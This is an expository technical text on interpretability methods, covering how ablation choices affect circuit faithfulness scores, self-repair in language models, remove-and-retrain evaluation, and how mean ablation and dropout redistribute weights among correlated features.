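The team that mapped GPT-2-small's circuit for indirect objects reported a faithfulness of 87%. They had replaced whole components outside the circuit with their means, and counted a component as part of the circuit only at the positions in the sentence where they thought it mattered. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. Cutting connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. When they also took positions into account, the median was well over 100%, even though this version of the test best matches the circuit's description. Scores were lower with resampling than with means, and lower when they ablated at every position. The score rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean, and was higher for sentences in which the repeated name comes first.

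The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1 on the same prompts. Averaging the differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The researchers who found the circuit averaged first, which also gave the lower score on their prompts.

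Scores varied widely from prompt to prompt. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent because the score is a ratio whose denominator can be close to zero. An average of 87% can come from a circuit that overshoots on some sentences and fails on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

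Another circuit they tested recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all the model's activations with means, it chose correctly about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they took the replacements from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to zero, because the inserted activations favored a wrong answer.

Miller and colleagues found the source of one disagreement in a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of the model's connections carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves such constant information unchanged but zero ablation removes it, so the connection appears necessary only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part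 of the true circuit but tested search algorithms that relied on resampling, so the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling both to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms found it perfectly.

One version of that circuit includes the mechanism that tracks position, and the other relies on that mechanism without including it, so neither is wrong. A faithfulness score depends on the procedure as well as the circuit, so two scores are comparable only if the procedures match.

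### Parts that matter for every task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether circuits that pass the usual tests are specific to their tasks. It covers five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and school science questions. Two automatic methods scored the importance of every component on each of 1,000 examples per task. The top 10% formed that example's circuit, and the components that appeared in at least half of the example circuits formed the task's circuit. The experimenters then ablated the task circuits on 200 new examples. They repeated the experiment using single neurons from the feed-forward blocks instead of whole components.

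The specificity gap in the table is the number of points of accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average number it loses when each of the other five circuits is ablated. Each cell gives the results for the two scoring methods.

| | Heads and feed-forward blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that lies in the task circuit (median) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
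| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components recur from one example to the next, and on most tasks removing them does more damage than removing a random set of components. But removing the circuit for a different task does nearly as much damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, one scoring method placed 17 components in all six circuits, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific to their tasks, but only a small part of each example's circuit recurs.

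A random control won't reveal this lack of specificity, because a random set will usually miss the parts that every task needs. The circuit for an unrelated task is a better second control. The method used to find the circuit also needs checking. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical sets), the circuits that the two scoring methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

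In one exception to the pattern, removing the neurons selected for indirect objects did not change accuracy on that task. Perhaps the scores were misleading and these neurons do little, or they matter but the rest of the network compensated for their removal.

### Two copies of one signal

Suppose the café's ice machine switches on if either thermometer reads above 25 degrees. On a hot afternoon both read 30. Replacing A's reading with its average, 20, leaves the machine on because B still reads 30. Replacing only B's reading also leaves it on. Replacing both turns the machine off.

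If "on" counts as 1 and "off" as 0, each thermometer has an ablation effect of 0 and the pair has an effect of 1. Discarding every part with no effect would remove both thermometers, and the machine would never start. Testing and discarding parts one at a time would remove whichever thermometer was tested first, and the other would then have an effect of 1. Either thermometer is sufficient to run the machine, so neither is necessary. A search for the smallest faithful circuit could return either one with a score of 100%.

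The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives a more sensible figure. The researcher considers every order in which the parts could be removed and averages how much the output falls when each part goes. If thermometer A goes first, the output stays the same, and then removing B lowers it by 1. If B goes first, the reverse happens. Each thermometer therefore gets a value of one half, and the two values add up to the effect of removing both. With ten copies of the signal, each would get a tenth.

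However, the Shapley value doesn't show how the parts combine. If the machine turned on only when both readings were above 25, removing either thermometer would turn it off. The first removal would lower the output by 1 and the second by 0, so each thermometer would again get one half. Only the effects of removing the thermometers separately and together distinguish the two designs. The exact calculation also requires the output for every subset of parts. Two thermometers have four subsets, but 20 attention heads have more than a million, so researchers have to use a sample of removal orders.

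### When later components change

In the ice machine, B's reading is the same whether or not A is working, but in a language model, components downstream of an ablation may change what they contribute, and the output may partly recover. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. An early example was the backup heads in GPT-2-small's circuit for indirect objects. The circuit's discoverers suspected that dropout was the cause, since it trains a network to work with units missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so self-repair can arise without it.

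One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenter replaces the layer's output and lets the rest of the network recompute. On 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. The result is unexpected because removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that use its output, which should make the total effect at least as large as the direct effect.

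McGrath and colleagues found two reasons why ablating an attention layer can have a small effect. First, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Second, some late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the preferred answer's logit lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was gone. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the recovery came from the feed-forward blocks.

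Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The layers after it have made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. One study measured this by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and averaged the self-repair over the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair when ablated, in models of several sizes and families. The self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, even for a single head. On some tokens it exceeded the loss, so the correct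 token's logit rose.

Part of the recovery needs no later head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size, a step known as LayerNorm in one common version. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so after the division everything else counts for more. Let S be the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it. For a head with no other components after it,

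change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. If the size had stayed the same, it would have changed by −0.5, so the 2% change in size offsets almost two fifths of the drop.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. They also found small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less of it when the head is missing. These neurons differed between prompts. Given this variety, Rushing and Nanda thought a single clear mechanism was unlikely.

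### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation: the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already counteracting a signal, and the ablation merely removes that signal.

Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of statements that differ only in the fact they assert, one true and one false, and had the model answer "True" or "False". In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, with a very large influence on the answer. Giving just these neurons the values they take on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's margin between the right and wrong answers.

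An ablation of the core inserts some value v. Let a be the core's activation on the statement itself, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. The dose d (λ in the paper's notation) is then

d = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is +1 if the core keeps its own value, 0 at the midpoint, which indicates neither verdict, and −1 if the core is given its partner's value. Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Inserting 4 gives a dose of 0, but zero ablation gives −2, well past the −1 that corresponds to "false". For another pair with activations of 4.5 and 3.5, zero ablation gives −8. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but it can also give a large dose when the two activations in a pair are similar. The usual methods therefore give each prompt a different dose, which the experimenter doesn't choose.

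Ahmad and colleagues chose the doses themselves and measured how much individual units later in the network contributed to the verdict at each one. A unit here is a neuron or another single direction in activation space. Its contribution E is the part of the margin that disappears when the experimenter gives the unit its value from the partner prompt, with the core dosed on both prompts. Within the natural range of doses, from −1 to 1, the contributions lay close to a straight line:

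E(d) = own + γd

The first term is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral. The slope γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit is a relay, which passes the core's signal on, if its slope is positive, and a counterweight if its slope is negative.

A counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, where d is 1, so it works against the right answer. Neutralising the core brings d to 0 and the unit's contribution to +1. A researcher running an ordinary ablation study would record a gain of 3 and might conclude that the unit had taken over the core's job, even though its slope had not changed.

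Ahmad and colleagues looked for such units without knowing how they would respond, by searching the models' weights for directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The core could influence 81 of these directions. Of those, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays), seven had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

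The main evidence against dormant spares is that the response is roughly linear. A component that switches on only when the core's signal is lost should stay level at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The held-out R², the share of variation the predictions explain, ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 by model family, and the median error was 9% of a unit's range of response.

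Units whose input weights align closely with the core's output weights tended to have steeper slopes, as one would expect if the connection were fixed. The rank correlations were 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However, this alignment predicts a unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it isn't specific to the slope.

The evidence comes mostly from one task, with the answer read at one position in the text. The linear law also holds only within the natural range of doses. The response levels off past full reversal, so the law doesn't apply to the doses of −2 and −8 in the example above, which ordinary zero ablation can produce. The held-out doses lay between the fitted ones, so the test shows a smooth response but can't rule out a gentle curve. Because the search selected units with recognisable vocabulary, the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for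 the rest of the network.

Ahmad and colleagues ran one test outside this task, on GPT-2-small's circuit for indirect objects. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This result supports their interpretation of the backup heads but does not explain the other three.

### One cause or several

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) confirms that parts of a network oppose one another even without ablation. It compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers tended to push in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. When the experimenters changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed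 roughly in proportion. A layer that works this way will correct less when an ablation removes what it was correcting, and the result will look like repair. The late feed-forward blocks in the Hydra experiments fit this description.

Patrawala and colleagues did not find opposition between neighbouring layers in two model families, one of which is GPT-2. Such opposition therefore can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2-small, though individual heads there may still have an opposing effect.

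The findings on rescaling of the residual stream are harder to fit into a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found possible. Both figures could be right, because Ahmad and colleagues reversed a neuron's signal, which need not shrink the stream, while Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's whole output, which often does. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary head ablation.

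The law also describes how a unit responds without identifying the mechanism. One head in GPT-2-small suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict, and some neurons in other models cancel the output of a particular head. Both would appear as counterweights, even though they do different things. The attention layer whose effect grew in the Hydra experiments might also be a counterweight, or it might respond in some other way.

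The best current explanation is that much self-repair happens because ablation removes opposition that was already there, and that rescaling adds to it whenever an ablation shrinks the stream. This is simpler than the earlier explanation, in which components detect a fault and take over. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that uneven doses may explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found, but they measured different models on a much narrower task.

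### Joint and graded ablation

A part can have a small effect because the model doesn't use it, because another part carries the same signal, or because later components offset the loss. Joint ablation is the most direct way to look for a second copy of the signal. The researcher removes the main heads, then measures how much more damage removing each candidate does than it did when the rest of the network was intact. In the ice machine, the effect of removing B rises from 0 to 1 once A is gone. The researcher can then repeat the steps with random heads in place of the main ones to measure how much of the increase would occur anyway in a damaged network.

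A negative result applies only to the combinations tested. GPT-2-small's attention heads form 10,296 pairs, and even testing them all would miss a signal with three copies, which would survive the removal of any two. Good candidates to ablate next are later components whose direct effects change after the first ablation. Searching further is especially worthwhile when a component has a large direct effect but a small total effect.

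In a graded ablation, the researcher changes a part's value from the original to the replacement in steps. Recording only the output is often not enough. For example, lowering A's reading from 30 to 20 one degree at a time never affects the ice machine, because B still reads 30. The researcher should also record what later components contribute at each step, then repeat the steps with the suspected copy removed. If a later component's contribution changes steadily, that suggests it was already offsetting the part's effect, while an abrupt change in its response suggests a mechanism that switches on past a threshold.

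Results from small steps may not hold for large ones. Garg and Beck (2026) used the same kind of graded test in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, though they studied how models recover from damaged prompts rather than from internal ablations. They moved an activation from its value on the clean prompt towards its value on the damaged one. A straight-line prediction of the answer's logit was accurate at a quarter of the distance, but its errors were much larger at the full distance, especially on prompts where the model had failed to recover.

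### Removing features and retraining

The third check is to remove features from the data and train a new model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) developed a version called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to evaluate methods that estimate which pixels matter most to an image classifier. The usual test blanked out the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. But accuracy may also fall because the classifier wasn't trained on images full of blanks.

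In ROAR, the estimator being tested ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance. The experimenters replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking is good, the new network should do worse than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels replaced. Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 estimators on three image collections and trained five networks for each condition.

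ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reached 76.68% accuracy on intact images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the random control, which replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining. Networks trained on such images reached 63.53%, which cut the loss from 76 points to 13. Missing information therefore could not explain most of the original fall.

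The popular estimators simple gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings in this test, and often did worse. All three calculate a pixel's importance from the trained network's weights, and they had appeared to work when the network was not retrained. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine estimates from many noisy copies of an image, did far better.

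Hooker and colleagues also built a small dataset in which they knew that only 4 of the 16 features carried information. They deliberately ranked the 12 useless features as most important. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until they had removed all 12 useless features and began removing the informative ones.

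Retraining reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it produces a different model. The new network may learn to use pixels that the first one ignored, so the 63-point gap on ImageNet reflects both the unfamiliarity of the altered images and this change in what the network uses. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR as a guide to the key features of a dataset rather than of one model. The score can stay steady even when the retrained model relies on different inputs, as when one of the café's thermometers takes over the other's weight.

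If the first model had ignored the removed features, it would perform just as well on the altered data, and retraining could find the same solution. So a clear drop in performance after successful retraining is good evidence that the first model used at least some of those features. If performance doesn't drop, we can't tell what the first model used.

The altered data can also contain new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, a blank patch in the shape of a bird might be enough to identify a bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the scores also have a persistent bias connected with blurriness, and advises caution when using them to rank estimators.

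If ablating a feature has a small effect, retraining without only that feature tells you little, because the finished model already predicts well without it and a new model should too. Retraining is more useful after a joint ablation has done serious damage. If the café loses both thermometers and the retrained rule predicts sales as well as before, some other input, such as the time of year, must carry the same information. If the predictions stay poor, the remaining inputs contain no adequate substitute for the thermometers, or none that this kind of model can learn to use.

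## How training with ablated inputs changes the weights

ROAR removes the same share of pixels from every image before retraining. Training with random ablation removes different features from different examples, so the model trains on examples with and without each feature. For a linear model trained on squared error, an exact formula gives the resulting weights.

### Mean ablation, dropout and inverted dropout

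Liu and colleagues compared mean ablation with inverted dropout, which replaces removed features with zero instead of their averages and divides the surviving ones by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, a surviving reading of 3 becomes 6. The division keeps each feature's average over the training data the same, because the feature is 0 half the time and doubled the other half.

The paper describes the scaling as division by the ablation probability, λ, but its algebra correctly divides by 1 − λ. The two are equal at λ = 0.5, which makes the error easy to miss. At λ = 0.1, dividing by λ would multiply the remaining inputs by 10 instead of 1.11.

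The original form of dropout doesn't scale anything during training and multiplies the finished weights by 1 − λ. Popular software uses the inverted form, which scales the remaining inputs during training, so the weights need no correction afterward. Helmbold and Long (2015) show in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* that both forms produce the same final weights. Engineers also apply dropout to hidden units, but the formulas here are for inputs.

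### The weights under mean ablation

Suppose thermometers A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and sales follow A exactly. All three quantities are standardised, meaning shifted and scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The best linear rule leaves an error that has no covariance with either thermometer, since otherwise a small change in a weight would reduce the error further. This gives one equation per thermometer:

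β_A + 0.9 β_B = 1

0.9 β_A + β_B = 0.9

The numbers on the right are the thermometers' covariances with sales. The solution is a weight of 1 on A and 0 on B, as expected, since A already gives the answer.

Mean ablation changes every number in these equations. A thermometer's covariance with sales shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ, because its reading varies with sales only when it is present. Its variance shrinks by the same factor. The covariance between the two thermometers shrinks by (1 − λ)², because both have to be present. Dividing both equations by 1 − λ leaves

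β_A + (1 − λ) 0.9 β_B = 1

(1 − λ) 0.9 β_A + β_B = 0.9

The only lasting change is that the two thermometers look less correlated than they are. At λ = 0.5, their apparent correlation is 0.45, and the weights become 0.746 for A and 0.564 for B. B adds nothing to A when both readings are present, but it gets a substantial weight because it is the best available predictor when A is missing.

For any number of features, Liu and colleagues prove that the weights approach

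β = ((1 − λ)XᵀX + nλV)⁻¹Xᵀy

as the number of ablated examples grows. Here X is a table with one row for each of the n original examples and one column for each feature, and y lists the answers, all measured from their averages. The matrix XᵀX holds n times the features' variances on its diagonal and n times their covariances elsewhere. V is a diagonal matrix of the variances. The first term shrinks all the entries of XᵀX, and the second restores the diagonal to its original size. Training therefore treats each feature as varying as much as before but sharing less with the others.

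If the features are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to ordinary least squares and mean ablation doesn't change the weights. In the café's first rule, the number of tables booked was unrelated to the temperature and had a weight of 2. It would keep that weight at any ablation rate below 1, because no other input can predict the booking figure when it is missing, and 2 is still the best weight when it is present.

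Herlau, Mørup and Schmidt (2015), in *Bayesian Dropout*, had already derived an equivalent formula by a different route, for dropout without rescaling. When features are centred, their average is zero, so dropout without rescaling is the same as mean ablation. They point out that as the ablation rate rises, each feature's weight approaches the value it would have if that feature were the only input. They describe this as a solution without co-adaptation, meaning that no weight depends on the values of the other weights.

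One example used chemical data with 19 observations and seven highly correlated features, each arranged to correlate positively with the answer. Dropout moved the weights towards an all-positive solution. Ridge and lasso, the more familiar penalties, shrink every weight towards zero as the penalty grows stronger. An all-positive solution is easier to explain to a user, because a negative weight on a feature that rises with the answer looks like a mistake even when it improves the fit.

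### Why reinforcing contributions lower the loss

Mean ablation is a way of altering data, but its effect on a linear model is the same as adding a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty depends on how the features' contributions vary together:

P = sum of the variances of the contributions − variance of the prediction

The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus all the covariances between them. P is therefore minus the summed covariance of the contributions, with each pair counted twice. Liu and colleagues call n times this quantity the Contribution Covariance Penalty. For centred data, a little algebra connects it directly to the loss in training:

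average loss on ablated data = (1 − λ)(average loss on complete data + λP) + λ × variance of y

The last term is the same for every choice of weights, so the training procedure minimises the part in brackets.

In the thermometer example, weights of 1 and 0 give a loss of 0 on complete data and a penalty of 0. The average loss on ablated data is 0.5, because the rule has no information when A is missing. Weights of 0.746 and 0.564 raise the loss on complete data to 0.125, but the two contributions rise and fall together, so the penalty P is −0.758 and the average loss on ablated data falls to 0.373. Because a negative penalty acts as a reward, it could lead training to increase both weights indefinitely, but the growing error on complete data prevents this.

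Contributions that oppose each other have the opposite effect. Suppose the thermometers have a correlation of 0.99, and fitting ordinary least squares to a small sample of sales data gives weights of 5 on A and −4 on B. When both read 1, the prediction is a sensible 1. Replacing B with its average raises the prediction to 5, and replacing A instead lowers it to −4. The penalty is 39.6, while the variance of the prediction itself is only 1.4.

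Even a little ablation removes this arrangement. At λ = 0.1, the weights change from 5 and −4 to 0.939 and 0.113. If the thermometers hang side by side, the difference between their readings is mostly measurement noise, and the new rule will probably predict better on new data. But if one hangs inside and the other by the door, the difference might indicate a draught that affects sales, and mean ablation discards that signal too. The data are the same in both cases, so you need to know about the café to tell whether the change is an improvement.

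The same distinction between variance and covariance appears in masked autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct hidden parts of an input from the visible parts. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) analyses a linear version. Training without masks rewards a compressed representation for capturing total variance, while training with masks rewards it only for capturing the covariances between different inputs. Masking therefore removes the incentive to represent a noisy sensor that varies a lot but isn't correlated with any other.

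### Inverted dropout shares in the same ratio

Inverted dropout leaves a feature's covariances with the answer and with the other features as they were, because the scaling compensates for the missing values. It increases each feature's variance instead. The weights approach

β = (XᵀX + n · λ/(1 − λ) · D)⁻¹Xᵀy

where D is a diagonal matrix of each feature's mean squared value before centring, which equals its variance plus the square of its mean. The last formula in Liu and colleagues' proof omits the n. Without it, the effect of dropout would wrongly fade as the dataset grew.

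If the features already have an average of zero, D is the same as V, and the matrix in brackets is exactly the one for mean ablation divided by 1 − λ. Its inverse is then 1 − λ times the inverse for mean ablation, so

weights from inverted dropout = (1 − λ) × weights from mean ablation

The two methods always divide the weight among centred features in the same ratio, but inverted dropout's weights are all smaller by the same factor. Both methods make identical predictions on the ablated training examples, because inverted dropout multiplies the surviving values by that factor. Their predictions differ after training, when the model receives complete, unscaled inputs. The table shows both methods for thermometers with a correlation of 0.9 and sales equal to A.

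| Ablation rate λ | Mean ablation: weights on A and B | Prediction when both read 1 | Inverted dropout: weights on A and B | Prediction when both read 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 and 0.000 | 1.00 | 1.000 and 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.788 and 0.262 | 1.05 | 0.709 and 0.236 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.746 and 0.564 | 1.31 | 0.373 and 0.282 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.927 and 0.817 | 1.74 | 0.093 and 0.082 | 0.17 |
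| Approaching 1 | 1.000 and 0.900 | 1.90 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The correct prediction in every row is 1. Mean ablation overshoots because each weight is large enough to partly compensate when the other thermometer is missing, so with both present the model counts the same heat twice. Near λ = 1, each thermometer has the weight it would need to predict sales alone. Inverted dropout undershoots, and at high rates the model predicts almost the same sales every day.

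Much of the error on complete inputs comes from weights that have the wrong scale. At λ = 0.5, the average squared error is 0.125 for mean ablation and 0.154 for inverted dropout. Multiplying the mean ablation weights by 0.77 whenever both thermometers work would cut the error to 0.037. This correction is specific to complete inputs, so an engineer would need to switch it off when a thermometer failed.

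The formulas assume that every feature has the same ablation rate, but the rates can differ. If only A fails, and training replaces it with its average half the time, the equations give weights of 0.319 on A and 0.756 on B. A gets less than half the weight of B, even though A carries all the information when the data is complete. When one sensor is known to be unreliable, ablating it at its actual failure rate can therefore produce a very different model from using one rate for all sensors.

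### How ridge regression differs

Ridge regression is the standard method for keeping weights small. It adds an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which adds the same constant to every diagonal entry of XᵀX. For standardised features, inverted dropout does the same, with the constant equal to nλ/(1 − λ), so the inverted dropout columns in the table above are also the ridge solutions. Both methods share weight between correlated features because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight.

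Mean ablation doesn't penalize large weights as such, so a feature that isn't correlated with any other keeps its full weight, whereas ridge shrinks it. At λ = 0.5, inverted dropout would reduce the café's weight for table bookings from 2 to 1.

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) explains that, for features on different scales, inverted dropout is equivalent to ridge regression applied after dividing each feature by a measure of its typical size. Ordinary ridge regression penalises a feature more if it has small values and therefore needs a large weight. In a simulation with 20 training examples by Herlau and colleagues, ridge and dropout performed about equally well when the features kept their original scales. When the researchers multiplied each feature by a random number before fitting the models, ridge did noticeably worse, while dropout was much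 less affected.

Dropout's effect also depends on the units of its inputs, which Liu and colleagues call undesirable. The penalty uses the raw mean squared value, so a feature whose average is far from zero is penalised far more. Suppose a thermometer averages 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2. At λ = 0.5, inverted dropout on the raw readings leaves it with about 1% of its least-squares weight. Converting the readings to Fahrenheit cuts this to about 0.3%, although the information is the same. Setting a raw reading to zero replaces it with a freezing temperature, which makes the thermometer unreliable, so training shrinks its weight. Engineers should subtract each feature's average before using dropout on inputs, which would leave this thermometer with 50% of its least-squares weight in either unit.

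The same mathematics applies when data are missing by accident and an analyst fills the gaps with a constant. *Naive imputation implicitly regularizes high-dimensional linear models* (Ayme, Boyer and colleagues, 2023) shows that filling gaps this way acts as a penalty on the model, even if the analyst didn't intend one.

How a model divides weight among correlated features can matter even when its accuracy doesn't change. Hospitals use prediction models to plan radiotherapy, adjusting the dose to each organ to lower the predicted risk of complications. The doses to neighbouring organs are closely correlated. If a model happens to put all the weight on one organ, the planning procedure may direct radiation at its neighbour, which appears harmless. Leeuwenberg, van Smeden and colleagues studied this problem in *Comparing methods addressing multi-collinearity when developing prediction models*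 (2021), using simulations based on 740 patients with head and neck cancer.

One study compared eight methods, including ridge, dropout and lasso, which tends to select one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Stronger correlation between features did not affect the quality of the predictions, but it made the choice of features less stable from one sample to the next. This happened with every method, especially those that select strongly, such as lasso. Spreading the weight across correlated features makes an organ less likely to receive a weight of zero by chance, but dropout and ridge did not eliminate the instability.

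### When random removal concentrates weight instead

Weight sharing depends on keeping the ablation rate fixed. Some methods adjust the rate during training, removing large weights less often than small ones. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk, 2021) shows that in a linear model such a rule has the opposite effect. A large weight gets a smaller penalty and can grow further, while a small one gets a larger penalty and shrinks towards zero. The thermometer that starts with a slight advantage would therefore tend to end up with all the weight. Engineers use these methods deliberately to produce sparse networks, which need less memory because most of their weights are zero.

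The theory also describes an average over all possible patterns of removal. Actual training takes a small step after each random pattern, and the randomness of those steps can affect the result. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024), in *Dropout Regularization Versus l2-Penalization in the Linear Model*, find that the relationship with ridge is subtler once they account for this randomness. They also describe a simplified variant of dropout that doesn't regularise at all. They note that earlier experiments had found a separate regularising effect from the noise in the training steps, which the averaged loss leaves out. The weights in the table minimise the averaged loss, so a particular training run may not land exactly on them.

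### Rare features in yes-or-no predictions

Many models predict a probability, such as the chance that a review is positive. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum z of the features and converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Wager and colleagues show that inverted dropout again amounts to adding a penalty, which for small disturbances is approximately

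½ · λ/(1 − λ) · Σ p(1 − p) x² β²

The sum runs over every feature of every example. In each term, x is the feature's value, β is its weight and p is the model's predicted probability for that example. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and close to 0 when p is near 0 or 1.

This penalty is lighter on features that are usually zero but informative when they appear. Suppose a model gives its predicted label a probability of 95% on 4 reviews out of 100 and 50% on the rest. A word that occurs once in each of those four reviews has a total factor of 4 × 0.0475 = 0.19. A word that occurs once in all 100 reviews has a factor of 24.19, so the penalty on the same weight is over a hundred times as large, whereas ridge would penalise both words equally.

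Wager and colleagues tested this with 50 informative features, each active in only 4% of examples, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. They gave all the features the same average squared value so that differences in scale could not explain any advantage. With 75 training examples, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test examples that contained informative features, and ridge 66%. On all test examples, most of which contained no useful information, dropout classified 55% correctly and ridge 53%.

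Real text gave a similar result. Across six document classification tasks, dropout was 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate than logistic regression with an L2 penalty. On IMDB film reviews, for example, accuracy rose from 87.14% to 88.70%. The penalty that dropout adds doesn't depend on the labels, so Wager and colleagues could estimate it better by including unlabelled reviews, which raised accuracy to 89.21%.

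A rare feature benefits only if the model is confident when the feature appears, which usually requires other features that point the same way. In the simulation, the informative features appeared in groups of ten, so they could support one another. The penalty would be larger for a rare word that always occurs in otherwise ambiguous reviews.

### When dropout shares weight between two features

The formula with p(1 − p) is an approximation that becomes less accurate when removing a feature changes the prediction a lot. Helmbold and Long studied the exact penalty. Suppose the café predicts whether it will run out of ice, and both thermometers read 1 on a hot afternoon. The next table shows the exact penalty for that afternoon at λ = 0.5. All four rules give a weighted sum of 4 and a probability of 98%.

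| Weights on A and B | Exact dropout penalty | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.19 | 10 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.16 | 8 |
| 8 and −4 | 2.16 | 80 |

Both penalties are lower for the even split and higher for cancellation, but they treat large weights differently. If A's weight stays at 4 and B's rises from 0 to 1, the sum of squares increases from 16 to 17, while the dropout penalty falls from 0.33 to 0.20 because the model is more likely to give the right answer when A is missing. Helmbold and Long prove that at λ = 0.5, if both features have positive values and one already has a positive weight, increasing the other's weight from zero always lowers the dropout penalty at first. Dropout therefore encourages the model to spread weight across features whose contributions usually have the same sign.

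A single large weight also adds little penalty. If all the other weights are zero, the penalty never exceeds λ ln 2 times the share of examples in which the feature is present, however large the weight becomes, whereas a ridge penalty has no upper limit. At λ = 0.5, the limit is 0.35 for a feature that is always present and 0.014 for one present in 4% of examples. The exact analysis thus supports the conclusion about rare features.

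But if two contributions have opposite signs in even one example that occurs with positive probability, multiplying both weights by ever larger numbers makes the penalty grow without limit. A model whose weights are all zero has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, so training will never produce weights with a higher penalty than that. If every afternoon is like the one in the table, the rule with weights of 8 and −4 has a penalty far above this limit.

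This penalty on disagreement can lead to the wrong model. In one of Helmbold and Long's constructed examples, the first of four indicators is correct 90% of the time. Exactly two of the other three are correct in every case, so a majority vote of those three is always right. Logistic regression with a weak L2 penalty learns this majority vote and makes no mistakes. Dropout at λ = 0.5 often removes some of the three, which are useful only as a group, so the model relies too much on the first indicator and is wrong at least 10% of the time.

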